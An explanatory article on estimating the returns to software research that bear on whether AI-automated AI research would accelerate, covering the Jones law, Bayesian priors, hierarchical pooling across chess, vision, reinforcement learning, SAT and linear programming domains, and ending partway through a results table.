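# Pooling across software domains and informative priors in estimates of returns to AI research

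## What is being estimated, and why is the AI record too short to settle it?

Progress in artificial intelligence comes partly from more computing power and partly from better software, meaning training methods, model designs and code that get the same result from less computation. Researchers summarise the software part as software efficiency, which measures how much less computation, running time or data a program needs for a given result than it needed in some starting year. AI systems already do some of the work of raising it. If they come to do all of it, each gain in efficiency will let the same computers run more AI researchers, which can look for the next gain. Whether this loop speeds up or fades out depends largely on what economists call the returns to research effort, written r.

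r is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run when research input doubles once, so doubling the input multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Suppose a field goes from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 and stays there. If r is 0.5, efficiency ends up about 1.4 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If r is 1, it ends up twice as high, and if r is 2, four times as high.

### The Jones law of motion

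The equation behind r comes from the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of methods for fitting it, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, or efficiency. On the right, I is research input, which analysts measure by researchers, published papers, spending or another proxy. The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to research input at a given moment. A value below 1 means that doubling research input less than doubles the growth rate, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how fast progress gets harder as A rises. With input held constant, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. The constant θ sets the overall scale.

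If I is constant, the solution to the equation is A^β = A₀^β + βθ I^λ t, where A₀ is the starting efficiency and t is time. Once A₀^β is small relative to the other term, A is proportional to I^(λ/β). Doubling I then multiplies A by 2^(λ/β), so r = λ/β.

There is a second route, and most published estimates for AI take some version of it. Suppose that A and I both grow exponentially, at constant rates g_A and g_I. The left side of the Jones law is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, which requires λ g_I = β g_A. Rearranging gives

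r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If efficiency grows at 60% a year while research input grows at 40%, r is 1.5. This method is appealing because it requires only two average growth rates and one division.

The formula can be badly wrong when growth is not steady. Erdil and colleagues found that the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, grew 55% a year while research input (the number of test runs of proposed changes) grew 23%, a ratio of about 2.4. Fitting the full law to the same history gave 0.83. They show that when inputs are rising, the ratio becomes accurate if λ is large but can be misleading if λ is small, and they estimated λ for Stockfish at only 0.39.

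### Why the threshold is 1

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a companion piece from the research organisation where the survey's three authors worked, takes the case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, c. Research input is then c × A, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the machines can run. Putting that into the Jones law gives

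(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now depends only on A, and it rises with A if λ exceeds β, that is, if r exceeds 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles research input, which produces r further doublings of efficiency. Growth therefore accelerates if r is above 1, stays exponential if r is exactly 1, and slows without ever quite stopping if r is below 1. A has to be the efficiency of running AI researchers, but Epoch AI points out that some of the available series measure other things, such as the computation needed for training.

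The value of r determines whether growth speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(β(r−1)), so an r of 1.2 raises the growth rate by 7% per doubling if β is 0.5 and by 32% if β is 2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same expression in a richer model that separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In that model, growth accelerates only if the returns on both are above 1, so an r above 1 for efficiency is necessary but not sufficient.

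Taken literally, the equation with r above 1 sends A to infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and shows how much the result owes to the choice of a power law. If dA/dt were proportional to A log A instead, growth would outrun every exponential and still never reach infinity at any finite date. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β but is otherwise a different number.)

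A more consequential assumption is that research needs only cognitive labour (reading, designing, coding and deciding), not computing for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add research computing as a second input. If labour can readily substitute for computing, the test r > 1 still applies. If the two are complements, a fixed stock of computers limits useful research effort however many AI researchers it runs. Acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises (a negative β), which they consider fairly implausible. In their data, 27 yearly observations on four AI companies, labour and computing looked like substitutes under one specification and complements under another.

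The Cobb-Douglas form lies between these extremes. In it, a 1% increase in an input always changes output by the same percentage. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, put computing's weight at about two thirds. Labour then accounts for only the remaining third of the response, so λ/β would have to exceed 3, compared with 1 in the simple loop.

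### Counting observations

Even with the simple law and the simple loop, estimating r from AI's own history is hard. The law has three unknowns: θ, λ and β. For any two dates its solution reads

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ × (the integral of I^λ from t₁ to t₂)

so each pair of successive efficiency measurements, together with a record of research input in between, supplies one equation. Three unknowns need three pairs, and three pairs need four dated values of A. Real records also contain noise, whose size is a fourth unknown. Erdil and colleagues accordingly put the minimum at four data points, each of which is a pair, so an analyst needs five dated values. That is a bare minimum. It leaves nothing over for checking whether the law fits at all.

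Most AI domains fall far short of it. For computer vision, the survey has a single doubling time of nine months, averaged over 2012 to 2022. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, the figure is eleven months over 2015 to 2019. Ho and Whitfill add language models, but they too have only an average growth rate, so they assume that progress ran at a constant pace. They note that the arrival of reasoning models may have marked an acceleration.

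A single average growth rate amounts to one pair of measurements, which can't rule out any value of r. For any positive λ and β, some value of θ makes the curve pass through both endpoints, so an r of 0.3 and an r of 3 both fit perfectly. The estimate comes from the extra assumption of steady growth, which two endpoints cannot test.

The rate of efficiency growth is uncertain. Tadepalli reports a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for that nine-month doubling time in computer vision. In his simulations of whether AI progress becomes self-accelerating, learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

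Would a longer record fix this? Only if it were also an uneven one. In logarithms the Jones law is a straight-line relation,

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

and a regression can separate β from λ only when ln A and ln I move differently. If both quantities grow exponentially, their logarithms climb in lockstep. With efficiency growing twice as fast as input, λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 fit exactly as well as λ = 2 and β = 1, and another fifty years of the same growth would not tell them apart. The ratio is all that the data can reveal.

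Near-steady growth causes almost the same problem. If the two logarithms have correlation ρ, the effective sample size for estimating λ and β separately is multiplied by 1 − ρ². Erdil and colleagues give the example of American productivity and research input from 1948 to 2014, where a correlation of 0.974 makes 67 yearly values equivalent to about three. The ratio r is less affected than λ and β, but β also governs the pace of the loop, so that pace remains uncertain. Stockfish avoids the problem because its test runs did not rise in step with its efficiency and because the fit could use 255 values of A. In the AI domains above, inputs did rise in step with efficiency, and there are fewer values to fit.

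### Adding outside information to weak data

When data alone cannot determine a number precisely, Bayesian statistics combines them with what an analyst already had reason to believe. The prior is a probability distribution over the possible values of r before seeing the data. The likelihood measures how well each value explains the data. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product so that the probabilities sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over r after seeing the data.

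The arithmetic is simplest on the natural logarithm of r. Errors in a ratio are naturally factors (too high by a factor of 1.5, say), and logarithms turn factors into sums. Write x for ln r. Let the prior be a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and let the data give an estimate y with standard error e. This e is the log standard error: a value of 0.33 means roughly a factor of 1.4 either way. Multiplying two bell curves adds their exponents:

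−(x − m)²/(2s²) − (x − y)²/(2e²)

The sum of two quadratics in x is another quadratic, so the posterior is also normal. Completing the square gives its mean and variance:

posterior mean = (m/s² + y/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

posterior variance = 1 / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Precision is one over the variance. The posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision, and the posterior precision is the sum of those two precisions.

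An example with invented numbers shows how the prior affects the estimate. Suppose the AI data give r = 2 with a log standard error of 0.6, which implies a 95% range of about 0.6 to 6.5 and an 88% probability that r exceeds 1. Suppose also that the prior is centred on r = 1 with a log standard deviation of 0.3. The precisions are 2.8 for the data and 11.1 for the prior, so the data get a weight of 0.2 and the prior 0.8. The posterior mean of ln r is 0.2 × 0.69, or 0.14, which puts r at about 1.15 with a 95% range of 0.7 to 1.9. The probability that r exceeds 1 drops to 70%. With a prior log standard deviation of 3, the data would get a weight of 0.96 and the estimate of r would be 1.95.

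The posterior variance in this formula does not depend on the distance between m and y, so the range narrows by the same amount whether the prior and the data agree or disagree. A narrow posterior is therefore not evidence that the two agree.

Erdil and colleagues recommend fairly vague priors in domains where little is known. They warn against basing a prior on beliefs that came from the data, which would count the same evidence twice. They allow a narrower prior where there are good independent reasons for one, and there are two obvious places to look for such reasons.

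One source of evidence is other software. Programmers have spent decades improving chess engines, SAT solvers (programs that determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula) and solvers for linear programming, the problem of finding the best allocation under linear constraints. Each domain has its own r. A hierarchical model treats these values as draws from a shared distribution and estimates them together with that distribution's centre and spread. This moves each domain's estimate toward the shared centre, most strongly where the domain's own data are weakest, and is called partial pooling. For an AI domain with only one growth rate, the other domains supply much of the prior.

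The other place is the economy as a whole. Economists have fitted the Jones law to total factor productivity, the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain, with national research effort as the input. An analyst can turn the resulting estimate into an informative prior, one narrow enough to move the answer noticeably, by using its logarithm as m. The analyst can then update this prior on the AI growth rates with the formula above. Choosing the standard deviation s takes more judgement, since it has to cover both the statistical error in the economy-wide estimate and the possibility that returns to AI software research are quite different from returns to research in general.

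## What can one growth rate and a vague prior establish?

Erdil and colleagues developed a Bayesian estimate of r for domains where only one average growth rate is available, and applied it to computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. They estimated r separately for each domain, so data from one did not affect the estimates for the others. This makes their four results a natural baseline for pooled estimates. Much of what looks like evidence about r in their results comes from the choice of prior.

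### The growth rates and author counts

The efficiency figures differ in what they measure and in quality. The nine-month doubling time for computer vision refers to the computation needed for training, while the eleven-month figure for reinforcement learning refers to sample efficiency, the amount of experience a program needs. Linear programming improved ninefold over the 20 years to 2018, a doubling every 6.3 years.

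Erdil and colleagues inferred the SAT figure from one sentence in the abstract of *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020), which concluded that progress in algorithms "has at least as much impact as the progress on the hardware side". They combined this with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years, and gave SAT solvers a doubling time of two years from 1997 to 2018. Read literally, "at least as much" sets only a minimum rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues also note that progress on particular SAT problems has been both faster and slower than a two-year doubling time implies.

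Research input was the number of different people who had published papers on each subject, counted using OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work. A paper counted towards computer vision only if it was labelled both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). For the other three subjects, a paper needed only one label.

The simple ratio of growth rates, g_A/g_I, equals the doubling time of authors divided by the doubling time of efficiency. The table below shows the author doubling times implied by the published ratios. The last column is the log standard error that a normal distribution would need to match the width of each 90% interval.

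| Domain | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Growth ratio | Posterior median of r (90% interval) | Log standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | 0.63 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) | 0.51 |
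| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) | 0.77 |

All four medians are above 1. In computer vision and reinforcement learning, the 25th percentiles are also above 1 (1.24 and 1.10), so the posterior probability that r exceeds 1 is more than 75% in each. For linear programming, that probability is only a little over half. Epoch AI describes the finding that r exceeds 1 as not statistically significant. That is true for three of the domains, but the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. However, the growth rate for SAT solvers came from an abstract. Epoch AI puts more weight on its chess estimate of 0.83, which uses a proper time series.

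### The update, step by step

The Jones law gives one exact path for efficiency once its parameters and the research input are fixed. A Bayesian update needs a probability for each possible outcome, so Erdil and colleagues added random shocks:

dA/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ dt + σ A^(−β/2) I^(λ/2) dW

The first term is the original law. In the second, dW is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance dt, and σ sets the size of the shocks. The shock is also multiplied by the square root of A^(−β) I^λ, the factor that drives ordinary progress. The square root appears because more research input is treated as more research time passing per year. Doubling that time doubles expected progress but increases the typical random deviation only by a factor of √2, because the shocks are independent.

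This choice is also practical, because substituting X = A^β turns the equation into a Feller diffusion, a random process whose shocks shrink as it approaches zero. David Roodman had already published an exact formula for its probability density. An exact formula is useful here because approximations that work for daily chess data fail when the two measurements are ten or twenty years apart.

For any values of λ, β, θ and σ, the formula gives the probability density of the final efficiency, given the starting efficiency and the author counts in between. This density is the likelihood. With only one such observation per domain and four unknowns, maximum likelihood would have no unique answer, so the estimate also uses a prior over the four parameters. The product of prior and likelihood is proportional to the posterior, which is estimated with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that samples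 parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability.

For λ and β they used half-Cauchy priors with unit scale. The density is 2/(π(1 + x²)) for positive x. Its median is 1 and its tail is very long: the central 90% of the probability runs from 0.078 to 12.7. Since λ and β are independent in the prior, r = λ/β has the density

(4/π²) × ln r / (r² − 1)

which has a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5. Swapping λ and β turns r into 1/r and leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior probability that r exceeds 1 is exactly one half. On the natural-log scale its standard deviation is π/√2, or about 2.2.

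This prior is about as vague as a usable one can be, with an interval that spans a factor of 1,400. After one observation, the interval for computer vision narrows to a factor of 3.

### Why one observation narrows r so much

Since a single growth rate on its own fits any r, the narrowing has to come from the prior on θ.

θ is awkward to put a prior on because its units depend on λ and β. Erdil and colleagues got round this by measuring A and I relative to their starting values, so that θ is simply the growth rate of efficiency at the start of the record. They then needed a time scale, since a growth rate of 0.5 means one thing per year and another per decade. They chose 1/(r g_I), where g_I is the average growth rate of the author count. This amounts to writing

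θ = k × r × g_I

and putting a half-Cauchy prior on the multiplier k, with an extra term when β is below 1 that keeps efficiency positive.

The quantity r × g_I is the growth rate that efficiency would have in a steady state. So k is the ratio of the domain's initial growth rate to its steady one, and the prior has a median of about 1 for it. If the author count grows exponentially and the noise is small enough to ignore, solving the Jones law gives

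A^β = 1 + k(I^λ − 1)

When k is exactly 1, this reduces to A = I^r at every date. The growth ratio then equals r for any λ and β, so a single growth rate determines r. All remaining uncertainty about r comes from noise and from the possibility that k is not 1.

In linear programming, efficiency rose ninefold while the author count rose about 4.3-fold. If β is 1, an r of 0.3 reproduces the ninefold gain when k is 14.6, with efficiency growth falling from 32% a year to 5%. An r of 3 reproduces it equally well when k is 0.10, with growth rising from 2% a year to 20%. These histories can't be told apart from the average growth rate alone, though a yearly efficiency series would easily distinguish them. The half-Cauchy prior counts against both, giving a 4% probability to a k of 14.6 or more and 7% to a k of 0.10 or less.

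Although the prior on r is vague, the prior on the shape of the growth path is informative. Erdil and colleagues state that they chose the time scale to make joint exponential growth the typical outcome, because they had seen such growth in many different domains. This is reasonable background knowledge about technology, and using it informally borrows information across domains before anyone writes down a hierarchical model.

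They warn that the choice of time scale matters a good deal. With only one data point, if progress is much slower than the chosen time scale would suggest, the posterior shifts toward small values of r, so that diminishing returns account for part of the slowness. More generally, they say that estimates from so little data remain sensitive to the exact form of the prior, and that the posterior intervals do not capture all the uncertainty an analyst should have.

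The same equation explains why the intervals differ so much in width even though each rests on one observation. With β = 1 again, varying k from 0.5 to 2 moves r from 1.1 to 1.9 for linear programming, but only from 1.3 to 1.6 for computer vision. Efficiency in vision rose about 10,000-fold over the recorded period, and after that much growth it makes little difference whether the field started at half or twice its steady rate. The recorded gains were smaller for SAT solvers (about 1,400-fold), reinforcement learning (about 21-fold) and linear programming (about 9-fold), and their intervals get wider in that order.

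The interval for vision is tight because the total gain was large and the estimate assumes that one pair of exponents governed all of it.

### How far the posteriors depart from the simple ratios

For vision and reinforcement learning, the posterior medians are 1% and 5% below the growth ratios, so dividing the two growth rates gives nearly the same central estimates. The gap is 15% for SAT solvers and 29% for linear programming, where the growth ratio of 1.51 is well above the threshold but the median of 1.08 is barely above it.

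The prior on r has its median at 1, so the estimates should shrink somewhat toward 1. With the growth ratio as the data estimate and the interval widths above setting the precision, the precision-weighting formula gives medians of roughly 1.44 for vision, 1.59 for reinforcement learning, 3.9 for SAT solvers and 1.4 for linear programming. The published medians agree for the two AI domains but are lower for SAT solvers (3.54) and linear programming (1.08). The prior on r does not seem strong enough to explain the full gap in these two slow-growing fields. The rest probably comes from the prior on the growth path, the noise term, or author counts that did not grow exponentially.

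Erdil and colleagues still prefer the Bayesian estimate to the simple ratio, because both depend on the Jones law being right and only the Bayesian estimate comes with an interval. This seems right, but the interval is the main thing the method adds, and its width depends heavily on assumptions about k for which these domains provide no evidence.

### λ and β remain close to their priors

The same posteriors contain much less information about λ and β separately. The prior median is 1 for both, and the posterior medians range from 0.65 to 1.29 for β and from 1.26 to 2.14 for λ. The 90% intervals are narrower than the prior's, but the upper end of each is still about 18 to 29 times the lower end. For computer vision, the interval is 0.22 to 4.05 for β and 0.29 to 6.02 for λ.

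r is much better determined than either exponent because the two move together. If λ and β were independent in the posterior for vision, intervals this wide would give r a 90% interval covering a factor of more than 60. The reported interval covers a factor of 3, which implies a correlation of about 0.93 between ln λ and ln β. The growth rate fixes their ratio, and the prior largely decides how to split it.

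SAT solvers show the split most clearly. Two identical priors centred on 1 would divide a ratio of 4.17 evenly on the log scale, putting λ near 2.0 and β near 0.5. The posterior medians are 2.14 and 0.65. This value of λ does not show that SAT researchers working in parallel make each other more productive.

Because β is uncertain, the pace of a feedback loop is too. With r at the median for vision, each doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by 7% if β is 0.22 and would more than triple it if β is 4.05. Given the prior, these data therefore provide some evidence on whether growth accelerates, but almost none on how sharply.

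### Errors outside the intervals

The model's noise term represents randomness in progress itself, not errors in measuring it, and the update takes each doubling time as given. The omitted error is large for vision. *Algorithmic Progress in Computer Vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), the source of the nine-month doubling time, gives a 95% range of 4 to 25 months. With the number of authors doubling every 13 months, that range would put the growth ratio anywhere from 0.5 to 3.3. Treating this as an independent error on the log scale raises the log standard error from 0.33 to about 0.57. The 90% interval for r then becomes roughly 0.6 to 3.7, and the probability that r exceeds 1 falls from 87% to 74%.

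The SAT solver estimate has no comparable error range because nobody measured the rate. A one-year doubling time would give a growth ratio of 8.3, and a four-year doubling time would give 2.1. The abstract's "at least" fits the faster figure better than the slower one, but it is weak evidence for the highest r of the four.

The choice of input measure can matter just as much. Erdil and colleagues point out that when a field is new, a narrow count of its researchers often grows far faster than a broad one, because it starts from a smaller base. Their vision count is narrow because it requires the deep learning label, and it starts in 2012, when few papers would have qualified. If the relevant community had doubled every 26 months instead of every 13, the growth ratio would be 2.9, above the top of the published interval. Erdil and colleagues say they had no principled way to choose between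 input measures, because comparing how well each one fits takes more data than these domains have.

### Adding language models

In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the same method to three areas of AI. They dropped SAT solvers and linear programming, kept vision and reinforcement learning, and added language models. They counted papers instead of authors, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. For language models, they counted papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning.

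The central estimate of r exceeded 1 in all three areas and was highest for language models, where the whole 90% interval was also above 1. Across the three areas the estimates straddled 1 and the intervals overlapped heavily, so the higher figure for language models is weak evidence of a real difference. Ho and Whitfill kept the prior under which exponential growth is the typical outcome, so the dependence on the growth path carries over. They also concede that estimates of this kind put λ above 1, which they consider unrealistic, and hope that the ratio is more reliable than its parts. (They made a separate estimate from the staff and computing of one AI company.)

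Paper counts can miss research from other fields that contributed to language models. The Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network. Work in computer vision heavily inspired that feature, but those vision papers are not counted as input to language models. Counting every vision paper would overstate the input, since many have no bearing on language.

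However, the growth rate is the weaker half of the calculation. Ho returned to it in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews estimates of how fast the training computation needed for a given capability has fallen. Including error bars, the estimates for pre-training, the initial phase in which a model learns from a large body of text, range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho's best guess, which also covers later stages of training, is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

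Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had objected that existing estimates of r assume only a 3-fold annual gain. The growth ratio is proportional to the logarithm of the annual gain, so replacing 3 with 10 multiplies the ratio by 2.1 if the input series stays the same. Across Ho's whole interval, the multiplier ranges from 0.6 to 3.6. This range alone is wider than the interval the Bayesian update produced for vision.

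Simply doubling r would be premature, though. Ho thinks much of the measured gain comes from better training data, on which AI companies now spend billions of dollars. Paper counts miss this spending, which is a kind of research input. If it has grown faster than the number of papers, the true r is lower than the ratio suggests.

Part of the gain may also depend on the size of the models. In experiments that Epoch AI discusses, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the gain grows with scale in this way, measured efficiency rises whenever companies train larger models, even if researchers discover nothing new, so attributing the whole gain to research input overstates r. The extrapolation from these experiments extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest run,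 which used 10^18 operations. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training computation, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

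## How does a hierarchical model share information between software domains?

Erdil and colleagues estimate r for reinforcement learning at 1.58, with a 90% interval from 0.46 to 3.67. They also have estimates for four other software domains, which seem worth using. A hierarchical model can use them without taking a plain average of all five, which would make sense only if r were the same everywhere. That is hard to believe of subjects as different as chess engines and linear programming. The model estimates how much r varies between domains, and that variation determines how far each estimate should move toward the others.

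Nobody appears to have published a hierarchical fit of r across software domains. The closest is an informal average in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that requires a single figure for software. It combines returns of about 1.25, taken from the domains in the survey, with an assumed λ of 0.4 to get a β of 0.32, and allows roughly an order of magnitude of uncertainty in β. The pooled figures that follow are illustrations calculated from published estimates.

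### The two-level model

Let y_i be the natural logarithm of the estimated r in domain i, x_i the logarithm of the true r, and s_i the log standard error of the estimate. The model has one line for the estimates and one for the true values:

y_i ~ Normal(x_i, s_i²)

x_i ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The top line describes estimation error, whose size is assumed to be known. The bottom line describes the distribution shared across domains, where the mean μ is the log of r in a typical domain and τ is the spread between domains. For example, a τ of 0.43 means that the true r in a domain typically differs from the centre by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

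For given μ and τ, the shared distribution is just a normal prior on x_i, so the posterior mean is again an average of y_i and μ weighted by their precisions, 1/s_i² and 1/τ². Rescaling the two weights so that they add up to 1 gives

posterior mean = (1 − B_i) y_i + B_i μ, where B_i = s_i² / (s_i² + τ²)

B_i is the weight on the shared mean. It is one half when an estimate's error is as large as the spread between domains, and it approaches 1 as the estimate gets noisier.

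If τ is infinite, every B_i is zero and each domain keeps its own estimate. Statisticians call this no pooling, and Erdil and colleagues used it. If τ is zero, every B_i is 1 and all domains get the same estimate, which is complete pooling. Values of τ between zero and infinity give partial pooling.

The mean μ also has to be estimated from the data. Together, the two lines imply that y_i is normal around μ with variance s_i² + τ², so the best estimate of μ is an average of the y_i with weights proportional to 1/(s_i² + τ²). Information passes between domains through this estimate, so the chess data affect the estimate for reinforcement learning.

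The standard teaching example is *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (Rubin, 1981), which analysed coaching in eight schools for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, a college entrance exam unrelated to SAT solvers. Phil Price (2014) retells it on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. In School A, coaching seemed to raise scores by 28 points, with a standard error of 15. The other seven estimates ranged from −3 to 18, and complete pooling gave 8 points for every school. Neither 28 nor 8 looks right for School A, because accepting 28 means ignoring the smaller effects measured in seven similar courses, while 8 is right only if coaching had exactly the same effect in every school, despite different teachers and students. Partial pooling gave about 10 points for School A, with a 50% probability that the effect was between 7 and 16.

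### Why pooling lowers total error

Moving an estimate away from its own data can reduce its error. Noisy estimates are more spread out than the true values behind them, so the most extreme estimates are usually extreme partly by luck.

Price had this problem when mapping household radon, a radioactive gas, in Minnesota. Counties with more than 100 measurements had averages between 83 and 136 becquerels per cubic metre. The highest average, 500, came from Lac Qui Parle County, where the survey had covered only two homes. The survey was much more likely to have picked two homes with unusually high levels than the whole county was to average 500. Price fitted the two-level model to the logarithms of the measurements, as one would for r, and added some explanatory variables. The resulting estimate for the county was 192, which is still higher than for a typical county in the state.

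A little algebra shows how much there is to gain. Suppose that every domain has the same error s and that an analyst moves each estimate a fraction B of the way to μ. The expected squared error in each domain, averaged over the shared distribution, is then

(1 − B)² s² + B² τ²

Here (1 − B)²s² is the remaining noise, and B²τ² is the error added by pulling estimates toward a common centre when the true values differ. The sum is smallest when B = s²/(s² + τ²), the weight derived above. It then equals (1 − B)s², compared with s² without pooling. Pooling therefore halves the expected squared error if s and τ are equal, and removes 80% of it if s is twice τ.

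This argument assumes that the true values come from a shared distribution. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved a result that doesn't need this assumption. For three or more independent normal estimates with equal, known errors, there is a rule with a smaller expected total squared error than the raw estimates whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. Stein explained this informally using geometry. With n estimates in units of their standard error, the sum of their squares exceeds the sum of the squared true values by about n. When n is large, the raw estimates taken together are therefore almost certainly too far from zero, and shrinking them toward zero helps.

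James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proposed multiplying each of the n estimates by 1 − (n − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared estimates, with each estimate measured in standard errors. The raw estimates have an expected total squared error of n. Under this rule, the expected error is only 2 if all the true values are zero, and it rises toward n as they move away from zero.

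The James-Stein rule is partial pooling. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) showed that if the true values come from a normal distribution around zero, the average value of (n − 2)/S is exactly s²/(s² + τ²), the pooling weight. The rule therefore estimates this weight from the data and applies it.

For software domains, the target is an estimated mean rather than a fixed point, which changes n − 2 to n − 3 and raises the minimum from three domains to four, so five is barely enough. With five equally noisy domains, the rule cuts the expected total squared error by 40% if all the true values are the same. If the true values are as spread out as the errors, the guaranteed reduction is only 13%. The five published estimates of r are not equally noisy, so this version of the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

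The gains can be much larger with more groups. Efron and Morris used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. The pooling weight was 0.79. Pooling reduced the total squared prediction error from 17.56 to 5.01 and brought the estimate closer to the actual average for 15 of the 18 players.

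They also showed that when errors are unequal, pooling can change the ranking of estimates as well as their values. Their example used rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. In the city with the highest raw rate, infections were 29% above what the ages of its residents would predict, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second-highest city was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. Pooling cut the first city's figure to 3.5%, below those of eleven other cities, but cut the second's only to 19%, which became the highest.

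### Why one domain may still lose

People who ask about r for AI research want an accurate estimate of that one number. Stein's theorem concerns the total error across domains, such as AI and linear programming, so it doesn't guarantee a better estimate for AI alone. Stein wrote that if only one of the means is of interest, the presence of the others cannot make it easier to estimate, and that a lower total error must come with larger errors for some components.

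For Roberto Clemente, one of the baseball players, pooling was slightly less accurate than the raw average. He hit .400 over his first 45 at-bats and .346 over the rest of the season, while pooling predicted .290. Efron and Morris had included him deliberately because his record in other years showed that he was an exceptional hitter. The model didn't include that record, so it treated his start as mostly luck.

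With 18 players, the expected squared error for a single player can be as much as 4.6 times that of the raw average. To limit this, Efron and Morris proposed capping how far any estimate can move from the raw average. A cap of about 0.7 standard errors lowered the worst case to 1.5 times while keeping 80% of the reduction in total error. Clemente's estimate under this cap was .351.

For the two-level model there is a simple test of when pooling helps a particular domain. Hold the true value x fixed and treat μ and τ as known. The expected squared error of the pooled estimate is (1 − B)²s² + B²(x − μ)², and this is less than s² whenever

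(x − μ)² < s² + 2τ²

Pooling improves a domain's estimate unless the domain is quite unusual. With μ and τ calculated from the five published estimates, pooling improves the estimate for reinforcement learning if its true r is between about 0.57 and 3.2, and the estimate for SAT solvers if their true r is between 0.62 and 3.0. The published estimate for SAT solvers is 3.54, and if that is right, pooling makes the estimate worse.

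The case for pooling a single AI domain with the others therefore depends on the claim that it is a plausible draw from the same distribution. That claim needs its own defence, because Stein's result doesn't justify pooling for a single domain.

### The five published estimates

The inputs are the chess estimate of 0.825 and the four posterior medians. Dividing the chess standard error of 0.15 by the estimate gives a log standard error of 0.18. The other four log standard errors come from the widths of the published 90% intervals.

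Complete pooling weights each estimate by 1/s², so chess gets 64% of the weight, vision 19%, SAT solvers 8%, reinforcement learning 5% and linear programming 4%. The pooled r is 1.08, with a 90% interval from 0.85 to 1.37.

Do the five estimates look as if they share one r? The usual check is to add up the squared distances from the pooled value, each divided by its s²:

Q = Σ (y_i − μ)² / s_i²

If the domains did not really differ, Q would average 4, one less than the number of domains. Q is actually 8.7, and chance alone would produce a value that high about 7% of the time. This is some evidence that the domains really differ, though not overwhelming evidence. SAT solvers account for 5.4 of the 8.7.

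The excess of Q over 4 also gives an estimate of τ. With w_i = 1/s_i², the average value of Q under the two-level model is 4 + Cτ², where C = Σw_i − Σw_i²/Σw_i. The DerSimonian-Laird method, a standard tool for combining medical trials, sets this average equal to the observed Q and solves for τ². Here C is 25.9, so τ² = (8.69 − 4)/25.9 = 0.181, and τ is about 0.43.

With that τ, the pooled r rises from 1.08 to 1.36, with a 90% interval from 0.87 to 2.13. It rises because each domain is now weighted in proportion to 1/(s_i² + τ²). Since τ² is the same for every domain, a very small s_i² matters less. The weight on chess falls from 64% to 35%, and the four higher estimates gain the difference. This is reasonable because, if domains really differ, a very precise estimate for chess reveals a lot about chess but not so much about software in general.

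The table shows the results for each domain. The intervals account for uncertainty in μ but not in τ, and all probabilities use normal distributions on the log scale.

| Domain | Published r | Log standard error | Weight on shared mean | Pooled r (90% interval) | Probability that r exceeds 1, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.83 | 0.18 | 15% | 0.89 (0.67 to 1.18) | 15%, 25% |
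| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.33 | 37% | 1.41 (0.89 to 2.23) | 87%, 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.63 | 69% | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.75) | 77%, 81% |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 0.51 | 59% | 2.01 (1.10 to 3.66) | 99%, 97% |
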